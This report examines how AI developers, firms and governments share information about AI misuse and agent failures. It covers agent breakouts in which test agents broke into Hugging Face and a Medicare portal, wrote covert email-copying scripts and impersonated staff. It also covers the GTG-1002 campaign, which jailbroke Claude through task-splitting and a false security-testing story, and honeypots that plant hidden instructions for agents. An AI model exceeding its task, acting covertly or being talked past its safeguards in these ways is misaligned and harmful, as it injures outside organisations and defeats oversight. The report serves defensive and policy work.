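# Sharing information about AI misuse and agent failures

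## What is shared about AI agents, and for what purpose

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. People misuse agents, and agents also fail without being misused. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers, the firms that use their systems, governments and security groups began to tell one another about both problems. Some publish reports, some share information under private agreements, and some report because the law requires it.

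The people who need the information are often not the ones who first have it. In 2026 OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. The people running the portal needed to know sooner because they were the ones who could check what the agent had reached. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

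Long delays before disclosure are common. Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. It listed 59 cases at the end of October 2026, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure by the company involved, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* That figure includes the time before anyone noticed, and the ledger omits cases that companies never made public.

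### Agents, signals and incidents

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent by this definition. A large language model does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back. A further layer, the scaffold, connects the model to tools, memory and outside services. These parts matter here because any of them can cause a failure, and each may come from a different company.

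A signal is any piece of information that helps someone else notice, prevent or contain misuse or failure. OpenAI's knowledge of the Medicare breach was one. Other signals describe a misuse pattern, a recurring way people use AI systems to cause harm, so that others can recognise it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists OpenAI reports, going back to February 2024, that describe patterns such as phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), malware development and influence campaigns.

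An indicator is narrower than a misuse pattern. It is a technical trace, such as an address, an account feature or a file fingerprint, that a computer can match automatically. In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and exchange AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff used AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and extract indicators from it. Indicators are quick to use but can soon become outdated. The attacking agents worked from short-lived computing environments and kept moving their command channel between public services, so an address recorded on Saturday could well have been useless by Monday. A misuse pattern stays useful for longer, but someone has to read it and work out what to look for.

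The Hugging Face break-in was an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a serious unauthorised action. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's own, in the middle of a cybersecurity test, so it was also a control incident, in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits of its task with no operator or attacker directing it. Laws have their own definitions of what companies must report, which can be much narrower. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in California's statute.

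A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A month earlier, agents in a test by the company Trajectory Labs had probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

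The line between an incident and a near miss is blurry. *Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes a test AISI ran in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog. AISI calls the event an incident, which fits what the agents did, although the outcome was that of a near miss. The label can determine which channel an event is reported through and whether anyone has a duty to report it at all.

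In a cascading failure, a failure in one agent or component causes failures in others connected to it. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face attack (METR, 2026). It describes a typical path in which an agent came across an unsanctioned "message board" and then joined the attack. If posts by some agents led others to join, this was a cascading failure.

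### Sharing, reporting and response

People share information about AI misuse and agent failures for different purposes, but they tend to use one name for all of these exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and it runs a confidential exchange among its members. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities.

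| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
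| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In July 2026, Hugging Face responded to an intrusion by AI agents by closing the flaws that had let them in, rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing credentials. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It shared information by publishing an account with practical advice for other defenders and by telling AI providers that the safeguards on their models had blocked the forensic work. One team can respond, report and share in the same week, but each task needs different content and a different audience.

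Problems arise when a single mechanism has to serve more than one of these purposes. If telling competitors about a near miss in a private exchange triggers a legal duty to file a formal report, a developer will say less next time. The Forum expects companies to react this way, so it wants near misses and other low-severity events to go through voluntary channels, with mandatory reports reserved for events above a defined threshold. Broad reporting duties also make it harder for the authority receiving the reports to find the serious ones among the trivial. If the duties are vaguely worded, companies interpret them differently and nobody can compare the results. The authority also needs staff who know how to respond to reports. A reporting duty does not provide them, and having companies send reports to a public inbox does little to ensure that they are in place.

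The Frontier Model Forum has an interest in this argument because its members are among the companies that must comply with reporting laws. In slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST two days later, it stated that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. The brief offers reasoning but no measurement of how much companies withhold. Still, officials seem to share the worry about legal exposure. In November 2026, a US government task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure might report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The best reason not to rely entirely on voluntary disclosure comes from the same article, which reports that AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

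The Forum recommends reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, since a hurried report may be wrong. But OpenAI took that time in the Medicare case and then had to apologise for the delay. Setting separate deadlines for the first notice and the finished analysis can allow for both early warning and careful work. Australian officials needed to know early that an agent had got in, but the explanation of why it did so could have come later.

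### Why agents differ from ordinary software

Security teams have exchanged notices about software flaws for decades, most visibly through the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that the catalogue is a decent but inexact guide to what a disclosure about an AI agent should accomplish.

Many firms run the same few models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes foundation models as resource-intensive to produce and able to power a wide variety of applications. A weakness that one bank finds in its agent may therefore also exist in a hospital's agent. Ordinary programs share components too, though to a lesser degree. This makes the bank's observation very useful to organizations that have no connection with it, provided they learn which model it concerns.

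Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave a simulated target an invented company name that happened to match a real web domain. In the vast majority of runs the agents stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain without being instructed to. AISI likewise counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two of its test challenges.

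Testers can easily miss rare behaviour of this kind. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, and the runs are independent, a tester who makes fifty runs has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99 to the fiftieth power) of never seeing it. A firm that runs the same agent ten thousand times should expect to see it about a hundred times. The firm then has evidence that the developer lacks, but may struggle to pass it on in usable form. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which combines the views of 23 academic and industry experts, concludes that many agent security incidents will stay hard to understand and reproduce unless reports capture the agent's autonomy, delegation of work, memory and interactions with other agents.

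When ordinary software has a flaw, the vendor can usually write a patch for customers to install. After the Hugging Face breach, this approach suited only part of the problem. OpenAI reported a previously unknown flaw in third-party software to the vendor and worked with the vendor to resolve it. For the models themselves, the remedy was to improve protections in future training and evaluations, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises. That kind of repair is slower and less certain. OpenAI suspects, but is unsure, that the email scripts it disclosed in November arose from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. If so, a defence against one failure helped to produce another, and a warning to other developers would have to cover the defence as well. Until a corrected model exists, a deploying firm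 that hears about such a problem can restrict what its agents may access or monitor them more closely.

Finally, a single task can involve several organisations. When Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside lab, the developer, the tester and the three victims each had different information about the same events. In July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of its attackers' actions but did not know which model had carried them out, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and OpenAI published its own on 21 July, according to the references in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation can change the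 whole of a system if it governs every agent in it. Once its agents interact with those of other organisations, however, the interaction can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach, and on the open internet there may be no common authority.

### Adaptive governance as a loop

Evidence about agents keeps arriving after the rules are in place, so many proposals for sharing it rely on some form of adaptive governance, in which people make rules and safeguards expecting to revise them as they learn more. Someone observes what agents do, someone interprets the observations, someone with the authority to act decides how to respond, and someone revises the safeguard or rule. The cycle then repeats under the new conditions.

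Firms that deploy AI agents do much of the observing because they see the agents in real work. The European Union's AI Act relies on their observations of systems it classes as high-risk. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that deployers of these systems must assign human oversight, monitor the system in use, keep its logs and report certain risks and incidents. After a serious incident, they must notify the provider first and then the market surveillance authority. *The Law of Stop* proposes notifying both at the same time, so that what a regulator knows doesn't depend on the order of the notices.

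The developer does most of the interpretation because it has the model and its training records, and outside investigators such as METR act as a check. Standards bodies contribute common terms so that two firms can recognise when they are describing the same failure. Some of those terms are still missing, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends developing a taxonomy of AI security incidents. It also proposes a dedicated body to coordinate exchanges, possibly an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a member organisation through which an industry exchanges threat information.

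Each party makes decisions about what it controls. A developer can hold back a model or change its training, a deploying firm can withdraw an agent or narrow its access, and a regulator can enforce a rule or conclude that the rule didn't cover the event. Each party also revises its own rules or practices. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes developers updating their safety levels and policies for scaling up models when others tell them about new capabilities or risks. Standards bodies can turn a fix that works into shared practice. For lawmakers, Bommasani and colleagues recommend mechanisms for changing thresholds over time, including replacing a metric that no longer measures the right thing. These decisions and revisions have to happen quickly because agents' abilities grow within months, and a revision that takes a year may arrive after developers have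 replaced the agents that prompted it.

Judging whether an exchange helped requires knowing what kind of signal was shared and whether it had enough detail for the recipient to act on. It also requires knowing which channel was used, who received the information and how quickly, and what changed afterwards. The changes are the hardest to establish, because companies announce changes more readily than they document them, and a safeguard introduced after a warning may already have been in preparation. In the Medicare case, OpenAI reported a breach through a public inbox, a month late. As far as the public record shows, the change since then is that OpenAI now accepts that preliminary findings should be shared sooner.

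## Published misuse reports: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected suspicious activity on its service and traced it to an espionage operation. It labelled the group responsible GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November, about two months later. Public threat reports like this one describe how people have misused a developer's product so that any reader can look out for similar misuse.

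The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Some coverage did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by describing at least thirty organisations as breached.

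The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They built a framework around it that split each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude at once. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then explored networks, found and exploited weaknesses, and sorted the stolen data. Human operators chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude moved from exploring a network to breaking into it.

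Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The percentage covers running the attacks but not preparing them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without the AI. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

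Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also informed industry partners. Afterwards it improved its classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use, and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic gives no figures showing whether these measures catch more attackers.

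### What Anthropic published and what it held back

A misuse report can contain several kinds of information, each useful to different people. The attacker's identity matters most to governments. The attacker's aim helps an organisation judge whether it is a likely target. Security teams can use the pattern of behaviour to decide what to watch for and load the indicators into their software. Other AI developers can learn the most from an account of which safeguards failed, because their own models may have the same weakness.

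| Layer | Published in November 2025 | Left out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The label GTG-1002 and the judgement that China sponsored the group | The evidence for that judgement |
| Aim | Intelligence collection, and the sectors of the targets | The names of the targets |
| Pattern of behaviour | Six phases of the operation, the kinds of tool used, the division of work between people and AI | The prompts, the code and the framework itself |
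| Indicators | None | Technical traces, which Anthropic says it shared privately |
| Failed safeguards | The false story about security testing and the splitting of tasks | When the activity began and exactly what triggered detection |

The missing start date is a real gap, because without it nobody outside Anthropic can work out how long the safeguards failed. Anthropic writes that the deception worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign, and that the sustained nature of the attack eventually gave it away. Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep the exact trigger secret, since an attacker who knew it could stay just below it, but that reason does not apply to the start date.

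Some of the evidence about the group became public through the press. Klein told CyberScoop that its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

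### Too little for defenders, or too much for attackers

Security professionals complained mainly about the missing indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing a defender could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who objected that defenders received no indicators. The critics are right about the public document.

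It is harder to say how much this hurt defenders. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so fingerprints of those tools would also have matched a lot of innocent activity. Beaumont himself thought existing detection methods would most likely catch the tools, according to a BleepingComputer article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Addresses and account features would have been more distinctive until the attackers changed them.

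Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, or where the model had gone wrong. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures. This seems to me the stronger complaint, because such details would have helped defenders prepare for the next group as well as this one.

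Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but that he did not want to release them to the public. This answers part of the criticism, but it depends on his account. CyberScoop's article does not name the recipients or say when they received the indicators. An organisation that had no agreement and that Anthropic had not identified as a target got only the public report.

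The usual argument for withholding detail is that it can help attackers, though Klein does not give that reason in the article. Someone can learn a method from a working prompt or attack code, but almost nothing from a network address, although publishing the address does warn the group that investigators have found it. A writer at the security blog mbgsec (2025) accused Anthropic of withholding the technical data others needed for their own investigations while publishing a "blueprint" that any capable hacker could follow.

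"Blueprint" is too strong a word, because the report left out the framework, which was the hard part to build. The general idea was also already public. Earlier in 2025, according to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Still, Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that every class of attacker it investigated now used the operating model it had described the previous November, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of it. The 2026 report doesn't show whether the 2025 report helped the method spread.

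Defenders also used the report's description of the attackers' behaviour. MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of known attackers' techniques that security teams consult. Its entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* breaks the operation down into more than twenty techniques, which a team can compare with what its own systems can detect. Defenders could therefore use the report without indicators, but only after someone had translated its description into these techniques.

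By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing more. Its new report has "Indicators of compromise" sections for several groups, with details such as the addresses attackers operated from and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. It also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. This is close to what Beaumont and Easterly had asked for, though Anthropic does not attribute the change to them.

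The same report shows how attackers can make indicators go out of date. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the program until the product no longer detected it. But this repeated rebuilding is itself a misuse pattern that a developer can look for in the requests it receives.

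### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its rules between February 2024, when it published its first threat report, and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Further editions followed in February and June 2026, roughly one every four months. Google's Threat Intelligence Group issues its tracker about every three months. The February 2026 edition updated findings from November 2025, and another came out in May. Anthropic has published less regularly, with reports in March, August and November 2025 and then none until September 2026. The September report covers activity Anthropic disrupted as early as December 2025, so a reader who relied on that series could have waited about nine months to hear of a case.

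Much of OpenAI's material concerns fraud and propaganda. The February edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs of a foreign writer. One of its networks had already appeared in a 2025 report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage online criticism of the United States. The operators also had ChatGPT draft and polish their internal work reports, which showed OpenAI how they tried to avoid exposure. A social media company could hardly have learned that from the posts alone. Such reports are more useful to the platforms where the accounts post and the people whom the scammers approach than to a team defending a corporate network.

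Google's reports are closer to conventional security research because Google has more sources of evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the group's own research, misuse of the Gemini models, and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. Investigators at a victim's premises can find attacks made with any company's model. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, the group's chief analyst, Hultquist (2026), explains that the February edition sorts misuse into five categories, including malware that calls an AI model while running, early attempts to build attacking agents, and efforts to copy a model by questioning it at length.

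In May 2026 Google reported what may be the best case of a finding that helped in time. It had caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet, and believed the attacker had developed it with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that Google's discovery "may have prevented" this. The public report came afterwards, so any credit belongs to the early discovery.

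Periodic reports are too slow to stop an attack in progress. They are better suited to showing other developers and security teams which kinds of misuse have become common. In 2026, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that high-risk attackers differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated the AI's work, and no longer in their technical skill. A single case such as GTG-1002 could not have supported that conclusion. Anthropic then updated its classifiers based on the finding.

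Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* calls these publications marketing, designed to show customers that the developer detected and stopped the abuse, but warns security teams against dismissing them. The reports contain evidence that only the developers have.

### What developers cannot see

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude, yet it writes that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". This is plausible, but Anthropic cannot establish it from its own logs alone.

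Attackers often use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who did so and notes that people may switch models at different points in their work. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude to break into Mexican government bodies and water utilities, a breach researchers discovered in February 2026. In such cases, each developer sees only some of the requests, which may look harmless on their own. Frontier developers can piece some of them together by sharing information privately.

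Developers can share only the records they have, and someone who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves nothing in a developer's logs. The same would be true of an agent that spread copies of itself while running on such a model. In June 2025, Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* predicted that attackers would run their models locally within a year and that the visibility these logs provide would then be gone.

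That has not happened in every case. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes many attackers who still used Claude, some of them through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Hultquist reports that Google's analysts found underground services that claimed to have their own models but secretly relied on commercial ones. Attackers evidently still want the better commercial models despite the risk of getting caught.

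But developers' reports are a poor test of the prediction, because attackers who move to private models no longer appear in them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could build something in-house, and suspected that GTG-1002 wanted attention. More careful groups may also have been working elsewhere already, without being detected. Counts of misuse on commercial platforms therefore don't measure how common AI-driven attacks are overall.

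Even when investigators find an attack, they may not learn which model was behind it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as the driver of one campaign because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. A defender with access only to the attacked machines would have had to infer the model from the traffic.

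### Agent honeypots

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed agent honeypots as a source of evidence that does not depend on developers. A honeypot is a decoy system that looks valuable but has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. Defenders have used them since at least 1986. An agent honeypot would add ways to tell whether a visitor is an AI agent and would record what the visitor does. It could catch an agent running on a private open-weight model just as well as one running on Claude, provided the agent interacted with it.

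Palisade Research, an AI safety group, adapted a common type of decoy server to detect AI agents. It planted hidden instructions in the text that visitors receive. An agent driven by a language model may follow them and run a command that no person or conventional bot would run. The researchers also timed the replies, because agents answer much faster than people do. By early 2026 the decoy had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen looked like AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of those.

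Three in 21 million suggests that autonomous attackers were rare, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues draw that conclusion with reservations. The decoy received only a small share of internet traffic, most of it probably routine scanning of low-value targets. It could detect only fully autonomous agents, so it might have missed an operation like GTG-1002, where people paused to approve each major step. A group that picks its targets by hand would also have had little reason to visit the decoy.

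Hidden instructions may work less well as developers train models to ignore them. Pasquini and colleagues therefore use a decoy that withholds something the agent is seeking until the agent provides useful evidence. For example, the decoy might require a written record of a change before it releases a password. Models differ in wording and in the details they include, so the text helps to identify which model wrote it. The decoy may also ask the agent which model it is. Using both kinds of evidence, the system picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. In a separate test, it identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92 per cent of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the writing still held useful clues.

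These results come from controlled tests with a known list of candidate models. A real attacker may use a model that is not on the list, or may recognise the decoy and leave. In earlier research that Pasquini and colleagues cite, one attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt explained what to look for, and in 19 per cent when it did not. In a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional human testers interacted with decoys in a network, even when they had been warned.

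An attacker who spots a honeypot can also feed it false information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a case in which attackers fed research honeypots the web domains of legitimate security companies, which other organisations then blocked. Sharing the false information made the damage worse because each recipient trusted it without checking.

Cost limits who can run these systems. A simple decoy costs a few thousand dollars, while a large, realistic deployment can cost millions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to pay for research into which designs work, and they ask organisations that already run honeypots to start recording signs of AI agents now. Amazon, for example, operates tens of thousands of decoy sensors. Even rough counts from networks of that size would improve on the current evidence, which comes from a handful of research projects.

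## A confidential exchange between competitors: the Frontier Model Forum

When an attacker spreads work across several companies' models, each company holds only part of the evidence. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share such evidence confidentially. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six were parties to the agreement in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee.

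The Forum started with briefings on work that its members had already published. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives as examples OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from Anthropic. The Forum helped alert researchers at other companies who dealt with the same problems. It then spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what else they could share, and under what legal protection.

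### What members may share and how they may use it

Whatever a member shares has to belong to one of three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks belong here, and so does data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share the likely attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
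- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

These categories suit attacks on models better than failures of agents. A developer whose agent left its test environment could report the incident as a weakness or as a worrying degree of autonomy. It is less clear which category would cover a failure that spread between several companies' agents, since the flaw might lie in how the agents interacted.

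The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust training, for example with synthetic data that addresses a known safety gap |
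| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for a particular threat in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers play the attacker |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures |
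| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix flaws in the recipient's own systems |

Suppose Microsoft receives a set of jailbreaks that Anthropic has collected. Microsoft is allowed to try them on its own models, train the models to resist them and watch for customers who use them, but not to look through them for ideas for improving its products.

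That restriction probably provides much of the protection for intellectual property, because a company can share a valuable dataset with less fear that a rival will build on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, also says that a "legal and technical infrastructure" protects intellectual property and keeps the exchange within antitrust law. The update doesn't explain how the infrastructure works or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

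### Why antitrust law comes into it

Companies compete partly because they don't know what their rivals will do next. If two developers told each other their prices or the release dates of their next models, both could compete less hard without making an explicit deal. According to Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026), US law generally bars rivals from working together except in certain circumstances, such as designing industry standards. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, are illegal whatever the reason. Courts judge most others case by case, looking at the market, the effect on competition and the business justification.

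Using an intermediary does not remove the problem. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* explains that a platform can coordinate competitors who never speak to each other by collecting confidential data from all of them and using it to advise each one. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords, over this use of competitors' confidential data. An industry body that collects information from six rivals therefore has to be careful about what it collects.

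Sharing technical warnings carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis, describes that statement as a useful model for sharing jailbreaks, indicators and defensive techniques between AI developers. It considers discussions of model capabilities, training investment and release timing riskier. This could be awkward for the Forum's third category, because a developer that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also reveals how far its research has got.

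The agencies had published broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but they withdrew them without replacing them in December 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that companies now narrow or abandon useful projects because they can't tell what is legal. It wants the agencies to restore the old safe harbour, under which they generally did not challenge collaborations whose participants held no more than 20 per cent of the market. That would probably do little for the Forum, whose members must hold far more than a fifth of any market for frontier models. The Center also proposes a safe harbour for sharing threat intelligence, which would be more useful to the Forum's members.

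The Center also cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. It discusses a Lawfare analysis that suggests antitrust worries may discourage joint work on unreleased systems. That is possible, but a developer has plenty of other reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest competitor.

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC sought public comment on possible new guidance. *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the agencies were still focused on enforcement against sharing competitively sensitive information. The subject became much more contentious in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust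 Waiver* reports fears among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss Amodei's request as a ruse.

Most of that argument was about Amodei's call for the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Telling competitors about a jailbreak doesn't restrict anyone's output. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's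 current head, Stanley Woodward, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

Official guidance may be enough. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about joint slowdowns, most opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance or quick agency answers for companies that submit a specific plan. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. However, guidance covers only what the agencies intend to do. Private litigants can still sue, as Mondaq points out, although a court may find the guidance persuasive.

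### Results of the first year

The February 2026 update states that members shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. The Forum also used the exchange to develop documents on how models should respond to dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, and datasets for testing whether they respond that way. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack.

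This is useful work if it happened as described, but outsiders can't measure it. The Forum has not published how many items its members shared, how long a warning took to reach the other companies, or which safeguards changed as a result. In its 2025 assessment of developers, the Future of Life Institute wrote that "details on implementation and use are unclear". In a later update, the Forum named some kinds of material but gave no figures. Its May 2026 brief claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but doesn't describe any.

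Confidentiality explains only part of this. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and naming the company whose model it defeats could discourage that company from sharing the next one. Publishing a yearly total or the typical delay between discovery and sharing would carry neither risk. OpenAI already publishes the number of networks it disrupts without revealing how it caught each one.

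The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants secure channels to governments and plans to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May 2026 it was still "exploring" what would be appropriate to share with governments. Individual members had their own arrangements by then. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already had voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He asked for clear guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered, and on what antitrust and export control law allow companies to tell each other.

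### Distillation attacks

The best-documented use of the Forum's exchange concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In a distillation attack, someone copies the abilities of a rival's model without permission by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers.

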